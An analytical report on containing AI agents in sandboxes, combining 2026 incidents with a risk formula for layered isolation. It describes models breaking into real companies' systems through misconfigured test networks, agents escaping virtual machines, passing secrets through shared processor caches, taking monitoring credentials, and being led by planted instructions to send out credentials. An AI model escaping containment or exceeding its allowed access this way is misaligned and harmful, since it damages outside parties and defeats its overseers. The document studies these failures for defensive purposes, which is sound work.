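- **OpenAI:** according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular reported on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet through a misconfiguration and attacked a real website.
- **Meta:** in a statement quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service.
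- **Google:** it confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

These cases shouldn't count as four separate failures, because one supplier's mistake affected all four AI companies, much as one kernel flaw can defeat several filters. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, though Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Semafor reports that Irregular also stressed that no "sandbox escape" had taken place. That is true, but the models still entered other companies' systems.

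Poor coordination seems to have been part of the cause. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A connection can stay open through thousands of runs if each side assumes the other has closed it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

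Anthropic also reviewed recent tests it ran in its own sandboxes. It found no case in which a model broke the sandbox boundary to reach outside resources, but it found that models had used various misconfigurations. None of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This suggests that configuration mistakes are more common than the serious incidents they sometimes cause.

In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named certain networks that they could attack, but didn't say how they could use the rest of the internet. Because internet access was permitted, the agents' instructions were the main boundary. On 28 July, AISI noticed agents acting outside the test's scope and contained the activity within about an hour. It later identified 19 such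 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What failed in Anthropic's products

Anthropic's engineering account of its products shows the same pattern outside hacking tests. Anthropic calls the hypervisors, seccomp filters and gVisor it uses dependable, and says the part that failed was its own proxy, which decides which internet addresses an agent can contact.

Claude Cowork runs an agent's code in a virtual machine and uses a proxy to restrict its network traffic. The proxy allowed traffic to Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. Someone outside the company showed that an attacker could use this connection to send files from a user's folder to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The attack didn't breach the virtual machine, and the proxy applied its rule correctly.

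Anthropic now treats each entry on its list of permitted addresses as permission to use every function at that address, whereas it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. On the current view, counting a proxy's permitted destinations understates the number of ways out, because one large website can offer hundreds of functions, including some that accept uploads.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with harmful instructions, and Claude sent credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic says only limits on network and file access would reliably stop this, because the instructions appeared to come from the user.

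Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. Its evidence comes only from its own experience and doesn't include a count of how often attackers tested each part, although Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate the faults of its own software. OpenAI's case suggests that this conclusion is too narrow, because the package service that failed there was another company's product. In both cases, the part that failed carried traffic between the agent and the outside, so it couldn't block everything.

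Strong isolation can also make such failures harder to detect. Cowork's virtual machine keeps the agent away from the user's computer, but it also prevents security software on that computer from monitoring the agent. Administrators can retrieve records afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Adding a way round to the formula

Let b be the chance that an agent gets out by a way round the layers during a stated period. If it doesn't, it can still get out by breaking through them. As in the earlier calculation for the package proxy, the total risk is:

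P = b + (1 − b) × P(layers fail)

P(layers fail) is the chance that the agent crosses every layer when it finds no way round. It can come from the product rule, or from a model that allows for common causes. The table shows the total risk for several combinations:

| Chance of a way round (b) | Layers fail 1% of the time | Layers fail 0.1% of the time | Layers fail 0.01% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
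| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.01% |

The total risk can never be lower than b. If b is 1%, cutting the layers' chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% only about halves the total risk. If b is 10%, the same improvement reduces it by less than a tenth.

Small risks from several services also add up. If an agent can use five services and each independently has a 1% chance of offering a way around the layers, b is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

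The probability b equals a × u, where a is the chance that a way round exists and u is the chance that the agent finds and uses it. In the affected Irregular tests, a was 1 because the way round existed, but few agents used it to attack anyone. Anthropic's first review found attacks in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the figure at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

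A rate that low still matters when a company runs many tests. If each run independently has a one in 23,500 chance of attacking an outside system, the chance of at least one attack is 4% over 1,000 runs and 35% over 10,000. Anthropic's figure may be too low for runs with internet access, because some of the runs it reviewed may not have had it.

### Why vulnerability counts leave b out

The failure rates in earlier sections came from published flaws in containers, hypervisors and similar software. Most of the ways out described here would never appear in those counts:

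| What gave way | Would it appear among an isolation engine's CVEs? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service | No, any CVE would belong to Artifactory |
| Machine hosting OpenAI's package service | Yes, as a Linux kernel flaw |
| Internet connection left open at Irregular | No, it was a mistake in one organisation's setup |
| Permitted address in Claude Cowork | No, the isolation software worked as intended |
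| Late trust check in Claude Code | No, any CVE would belong to Claude Code |
| Internet access at AISI | No, AISI had allowed it |

One of the Artifactory flaws received a CVE, so an operator could estimate a disclosure rate for a commercial package service, just as for a hypervisor. But that rate would cover only part of b. Flaws in many in-house proxies never get CVEs, and a catalogue of product flaws can't record every connection that an administrator forgot to close. So an organisation could install every security update immediately and still have a large b.

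### Why the disclosed cases can't fix its value

Nobody knows how many comparable test environments exist, so there is no total to divide the failures by. Suppose OpenAI's environment and Irregular's were the only two with a serious bypass in 2026. With ten comparable environments, the 95% range for b, the yearly risk, would be about 2.5% to 56%. With 1,000, it would be about 0.02% to 0.7%. At the high end of these estimates, b would be far higher than any plausible failure rate for two good layers, while at the low end the layers would matter more.

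The number of failures is just as uncertain. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was collecting records for an outside investigation, and two of the organisations involved in the first three hadn't noticed anything. Irregular explains that the attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps, and that the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks like an attack anyway. Companies that haven't searched their records may have had similar incidents without knowing it. Even a thorough search for break-ins would miss openings that no agent had yet used.

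The known cases are also unusual in ways that could make b look too high. Nearly all the agents that broke into other organisations were taking hacking tests with reduced safeguards and had instructions to attack something. An agent that sorts invoices has much less reason to probe its surroundings. But OpenAI's agents first tried to get past the package service during ordinary training tasks, including filling in a spreadsheet, when they couldn't get the files they needed.

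The model also matters. Anthropic built a simulated hacking test whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are thousands of times higher than the rate of one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review, mainly because the simulation left the models no legitimate way to finish. Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, but the results show that a value of u from routine runs could be far too low for an agent whose task has become impossible.

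## What a stack of layers is worth and what improves it

To put one figure on a whole stack, an operator has to combine three risks: a way round the layers (b), a common cause that defeats every layer at once (c), and separate failures of each layer in turn. If the layers' own failure probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the total is:

P = b + (1 − b)[c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ]

All the terms have to refer to the same agent and the same period.

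### The example stack with every term included

Suppose, for illustration, that b (ways round the layers) is 3%, c (common causes) is 1%, the container fails 15% of the time and the virtual machine 5%. The probability that both layers fail separately is then 0.75%, and P is 4.7%. Ways round contribute 3.0 percentage points of P, common causes 1.0 and separate failures 0.7. An operator who only multiplied the two layers' failure rates would report 0.75%, about a sixth of P.

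A third layer that fails 10% of the time makes separate failures ten times rarer but lowers P only to 4.0%. A fourth would barely lower P further, because b and c alone add up to nearly 4.0%.

| Change to the example stack | P |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Halve c | 4.2% |
| Add a third layer that fails 10% of the time | 4.0% |
| Install fixes in 7 days instead of 30 | 4.0% |
| Halve b | 3.2% |
| Halve both b and c | 2.7% |

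The row for faster fixes assumes that the layers fail only through published flaws. If they do, installing updates promptly is worth as much as adding a layer.

### What the record allows

Published figures vary much more widely than these simple values. For strong layers, the table uses the low escape rates and a 7-day window, which leave the container open 11% of the time and the virtual machine 1%. For weak layers, it uses the high rates and a 30-day window, which leave them open 95% and 22% of the time. Nobody has measured c, so the table sets it at a tenth of the virtual machine's figure, following the earlier example in which one failure in ten had a common cause.

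| Layers | b = 0.02% | b = 5.6% | b = 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.2% | 5.8% | 56% |
| Weak | 23% | 27% | 66% |

The outer columns use the lowest and highest estimates of b from the 2026 incidents. Those estimates are yearly, whereas the layers' figures describe a single moment, so 56% is too high for a short run. The middle column uses a tenth of that value.

b accounts for nearly all the risk when layers are strong, unless it is tiny, while separate failures matter most when layers are weak, until b gets very large. So an operator who updates slowly should speed up updates first, and one who already updates within a week should look at the network.

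An agent that can use every published escape and runs for a year will almost certainly be able to escape the container at some point, and has a 42% to 96% chance of being able to escape the virtual machine too. Escapes through the layers then add more risk than ways around them, unless b is above roughly 30% to 50% for the year. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long agents can run and giving each one a fresh environment, which stops an agent from waiting for a new escape to appear or keeping access it has gained.

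### Fewer ways round

Removing permitted services lowers b directly. If the 3% in the example came from three services with a 1% risk each, removing two of them would cut P from 4.7% to 2.7%.

OpenAI's experience after July 2026 is the best evidence of how hard this is. According to OpenAI, it removed the package service from the affected research cluster, required every workload there to run in a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing connections. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described controls meant to prevent any single compromise from giving an agent unauthorised internet access.

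On 20 September a research model got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in the service that translates domain names into addresses. OpenAI suspended work on its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its own containment. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that had a limited connection to the internet, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). These included logging, monitoring and authentication services, which an operator might not think of as ways out.

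The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October under a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. This policy is stronger than filtering, but it doesn't guarantee that b is zero, since the September model wasn't supposed to have access either.

Most operators can't go that far because their agents need the internet to be useful, but they can check what they have allowed. Docker's documentation for its agent sandboxes warns that the default list of permitted addresses includes broad wildcards, some of which cover many services unrelated to AI, and advises users to remove the entries they don't need. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a strict setting in its testing software that requires operators to explicitly allow internet access, a GPU or web search,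 so any exception is deliberate, though it may still be unsafe.

Operators can also lower b by making agents less inclined to look for a way around the layers. OpenAI measured how often models attacked their surroundings during ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July incident, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls in place. If b fell from 3% to 0.03%, P would be about 1.8%. But developers often remove those safeguards when they test what a model can do, and the models they test this way are usually their most capable.

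### Less in common between layers

Using different code for each layer and sharing fewer components between layers should lower c. Some services already combine different kinds of layers. Google's Cloud Run, for example, puts a customer's container behind both a software kernel and a hardware-virtualized boundary.

Replacing the example stack's ordinary container with gVisor would give a similar design. In the published record, with a 30-day window, an ordinary container is open 39–95% of the time and gVisor 1–15%. With a virtual machine that is open 4–22% of the time as the other layer, the chance that both layers are open falls from 1.6–21% to 0.04–3.3%. If b and c stay at 3% and 1%, P falls from 5–24% to 4–7%. The largest part of the gain comes from improving a layer rather than adding one, and any reduction in c would lower P further.

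Red Hat tested a two-layer design in July 2026. It combined a microVM with OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that restricts what an agent can do and which addresses it can contact, and tried two attacks on each arrangement:

| Protection | Attempt to send secrets out | Known Linux kernel flaw |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | succeeded | stopped |
| OpenShell only | stopped | succeeded |
| Both | stopped | stopped |

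This is a good argument for combining the two, but it isn't evidence that their failure probabilities multiply. Only one layer had any effect on each attack, so the combined design still depended on a single layer both times. In the formula, OpenShell's network policy lowers b and the microVM lowers one of the p values. Red Hat sells the microVM product and chose attacks that would show the difference.

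OpenShell failed against the kernel flaw even with all its protections switched on, because it depends on the same kernel as the agent. OpenAI is trying to avoid this weakness in its network by enforcing restrictions both at the sandbox and in the infrastructure around it.

Hardware is harder to separate. In OpenAI's tests, agents in different microVMs passed each other secrets through their shared processor's cache, without a network connection or a shared file. DIGIT reports that most such channels were slow and would be difficult to use. But an agent may need to share only a password or a hint, and July's agents had already learned from one another through the package service. *Guillotine* (2025) proposes a hypervisor for AI models with dedicated support built into the processor. No such processor is on sale, so for now operators worried about shared hardware have to use separate machines.

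Shared files can undo isolation more simply. Docker lets several sandboxes use one store of agent skills, which are reusable instructions and scripts. An agent that can write to the store can change what an agent in another sandbox later runs.

### Official guidance

AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* divides isolation into three parts that operators can set separately. Tooling covers which tools a model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation is meant to stop the model from reaching the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls its contact with other systems. Host isolation therefore lowers c and the p values, while network isolation lowers b.

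AISI offers ordinary containers for getting started and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations, and it wants senior staff and technical leads to choose between them case by case. Its testing program, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends in commands when the model asks for them. A model that takes over its sandbox therefore doesn't automatically control the program that supervises it, though AISI says it is considering the risk that a sandboxed agent might attack Inspect. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research have adopted parts of the toolkit.

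The separation is useful because a high setting for one part doesn't make up for a low setting for another. AISI's own test in July allowed internet access, and agents acted outside the test's scope without escaping. The guidance doesn't give failure rates for its levels, which is reasonable given how little anyone knows about b and c.

### Faster fixes

Besides lowering the layers' p values, prompt updates may close ways round, since package services and proxies need fixes as well.

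Trail of Bits' test shows that the protection updates provide depends heavily on where they come from. The host ran Debian 12, an older Linux release that gets security fixes but otherwise changes slowly. After a full update, it still had one published flaw and another that developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem. The agent used the two together to escape. Trail of Bits now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement.

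When the tester rebuilt QEMU from the latest source, the agent found unpublished flaws and escaped again. But one of the four flaws it used in that final escape already had a fix in the main Linux source code that Debian hadn't yet included. With that fix installed, the agent would have had to do more work to find another flaw, though it might well have succeeded.

### Smaller and formally verified engines

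Removing code from a layer also removes any flaws in that code. A commenter on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini on one of the features involved in Trail of Bits' test. Only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed it, and Bonzini thought it should be retired.

Trail of Bits also ran its agent against Firecracker, a small microVM engine. The agent crashed the host through known flaws in the Linux kernel but didn't escape, and Trail of Bits calls Firecracker a substantially harder target. That was one test of one model. On 5 October, *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* (Antipov, 2026) reported that Vercel had confirmed a full escape from a virtual machine, a month after Firecracker had withstood a similar test. OpenAI's agents also combined flaws to get out of lightweight virtual machines and run code on the hosts. A small engine lowers p,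 but it still relies on a large host kernel.

Formal verification goes further than a testing record, which can only bound how often a layer fails. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it, with a computer checking each step. Such a proof can rule out whole classes of flaw, including ones nobody has found. seL4, a small operating-system kernel that can also serve as a hypervisor, has had one since 2009.

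If a proof made one layer in the example stack unbreakable, the separate-failure term would fall to zero. So would c, because a common cause has to defeat every layer. P would then equal b, or 3%. Real proofs fall somewhat short of this. They cover only the properties in their specifications and usually assume that the hardware behaves correctly, so they may not rule out messages passed through a processor's cache. They also can't stop an administrator from leaving a connection open. But for operators who have left few ways around the stack, verifying a layer could be worth far more than adding another unverified one.

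### Stopping a run between layers

Detection adds something the basic formula leaves out, which is the time an agent needs to get from one layer to the next. Let s be the chance that monitoring notices the first escape, R the time it takes to stop the run, and A the average time the agent needs to cross the next layer. If crossing times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of stopping the agent in time is:

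d = s × e^(−R/A)

Trail of Bits' agent crashed the host with a recently published flaw after about an hour, while its longer searches took around 12 hours. OpenAI's response times give a realistic range for R. It now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring surfaces a problem, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. In the September breach, monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the run continued until about two and a half hours after the first connection. On 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to start shutting runs down. With s at 90%, the chance of stopping the agent in time is:

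| Time to stop the run | Agent needs 12 hours | Agent needs 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83% | 33% |
| 2.5 hours | 73% | 7% |
| 5.5 hours | 57% | 0.4% |

Monitoring that works well against an agent searching for new flaws may therefore be nearly useless against one that already knows how to cross the next layer. People are the slow part of responding to an alert, and OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers one.

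In the example stack, monitoring that has an 83% chance of stopping the agent between the container and the virtual machine lowers P only from 4.7% to 4.1%, because it helps only when the layers fail separately. If monitoring were also 83% likely to stop agents that went around the layers or exploited a common cause of failure, P would fall to 0.8%, lower than with any other change considered here. This is a reason to monitor network services as closely as the sandbox.

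But some harm happens too quickly for this. In one case, real systems installed a malicious package within about an hour of one of Anthropic's models publishing it. The July break-in at Hugging Face took days, and OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before it happened. This is plausible, though OpenAI made that judgement already knowing what to look for.

False alarms are another problem. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 attacked an outside system. If a monitor caught 90% of such attacks but wrongly flagged 1% of other runs, it would raise about 260 false alarms for each real attack it caught, and tired staff might dismiss the real one.

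One remedy is to use signals that honest work almost never produces. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends canary tokens, which are hidden random values placed where an agent has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, it has accessed something it shouldn't have. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Another remedy is to judge a sequence of actions together, since each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI rebuilt its safeguards partly around this kind of monitoring after problems with a long-running model.

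OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Monitoring has to be separate from what it monitors, since July's agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Whether virtual machines are still enough

Trail of Bits concludes that we can no longer assume an ordinary virtual machine will hold a sufficiently advanced agent. Schneier, a security expert, agrees and introduces the findings with "It won't work". If an agent can escape a virtual machine on its own within a day, its probability p of getting through that layer is close to 1, and containment depends mostly on the container in front of the virtual machine.

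InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concludes from the same test that virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. The test's setup gives this some support. The tester used an older Linux release, had switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, and ran QEMU, which is far larger than Firecracker. Two of the three escapes used only flaws that had already been disclosed or fixed. A carefully maintained microVM would have been a much harder test.

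Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security company Escape, also supports the case for maintenance. AI agents escaped from misconfigured containers, but hardened runc containers and gVisor held in every test. That is encouraging for everyday use, though the strength of this evidence depends on how many escape attempts were made and how skilled they were.

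The strongest evidence against relying on maintenance alone is OpenAI's red-teaming, in which agents escaped from lightweight virtual machines that OpenAI had strengthened. The agents were told to escape and had a great deal of computing power and, in some cases, source code and technical documents. An agent doing ordinary work has none of these advantages, but a leading model in training may have comparable skill and many runs in which to use it.

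Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws. OpenAI's agents found a critical flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression library, and several affected projects have since released fixes. OpenAI also worked with the maintainers of Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker to fix flaws found in its tests.

Whether this favours defenders overall depends partly on who gets the stronger model first. A company sandboxing a released model can first have a newer model search the sandbox for flaws. A developer training its most capable model can't do that, because the model inside the sandbox may be better at finding flaws than any model available to test the sandbox. Virtual machines will therefore probably remain useful for most agents but become inadequate on their own for the few most capable ones.

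### Numbers a developer could defend

A developer can responsibly report what it measured. Suppose a particular model makes 3,000 attempts to escape a particular configuration, with 12 hours and full access to the source code for each attempt, and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three puts its chance of success below 0.1% per attempt. Even this result is consistent with a 63% chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 attempts.

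Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest stating security in terms of cost. If agents spend $10,000 trying to compromise a test environment and fail, its operator might treat it as effectively secure. They stress that this is no guarantee, and the environment would need regular retesting as models improve and prices fall. But a cost figure specifies how much effort the attacker made, which most claims about sandboxes don't.

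Developers could also publish how many days each layer was vulnerable to a known escape, how long their staff took to stop runs in drills, and which outside services their agents could use. Outsiders could check this information and see which term in the formula needed improvement, though none of it is a failure probability.

A developer couldn't responsibly multiply its layers' failure rates and announce a one-in-a-million risk. Supporting that figure would require three million clean attempts, which at 12 hours each is more than 4,000 years of running time. Many machines could share the work, but they would all be testing the same model, so we would learn little about its successor.

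It would be just as hard to support a claim that one company's stack is ten times safer than another's. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. Some apparent layers may deserve no credit. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands that found 69% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of bypass. An operator who counted such a list as a layer with a 10% failure rate would be claiming a tenfold improvement that probably doesn't exist.
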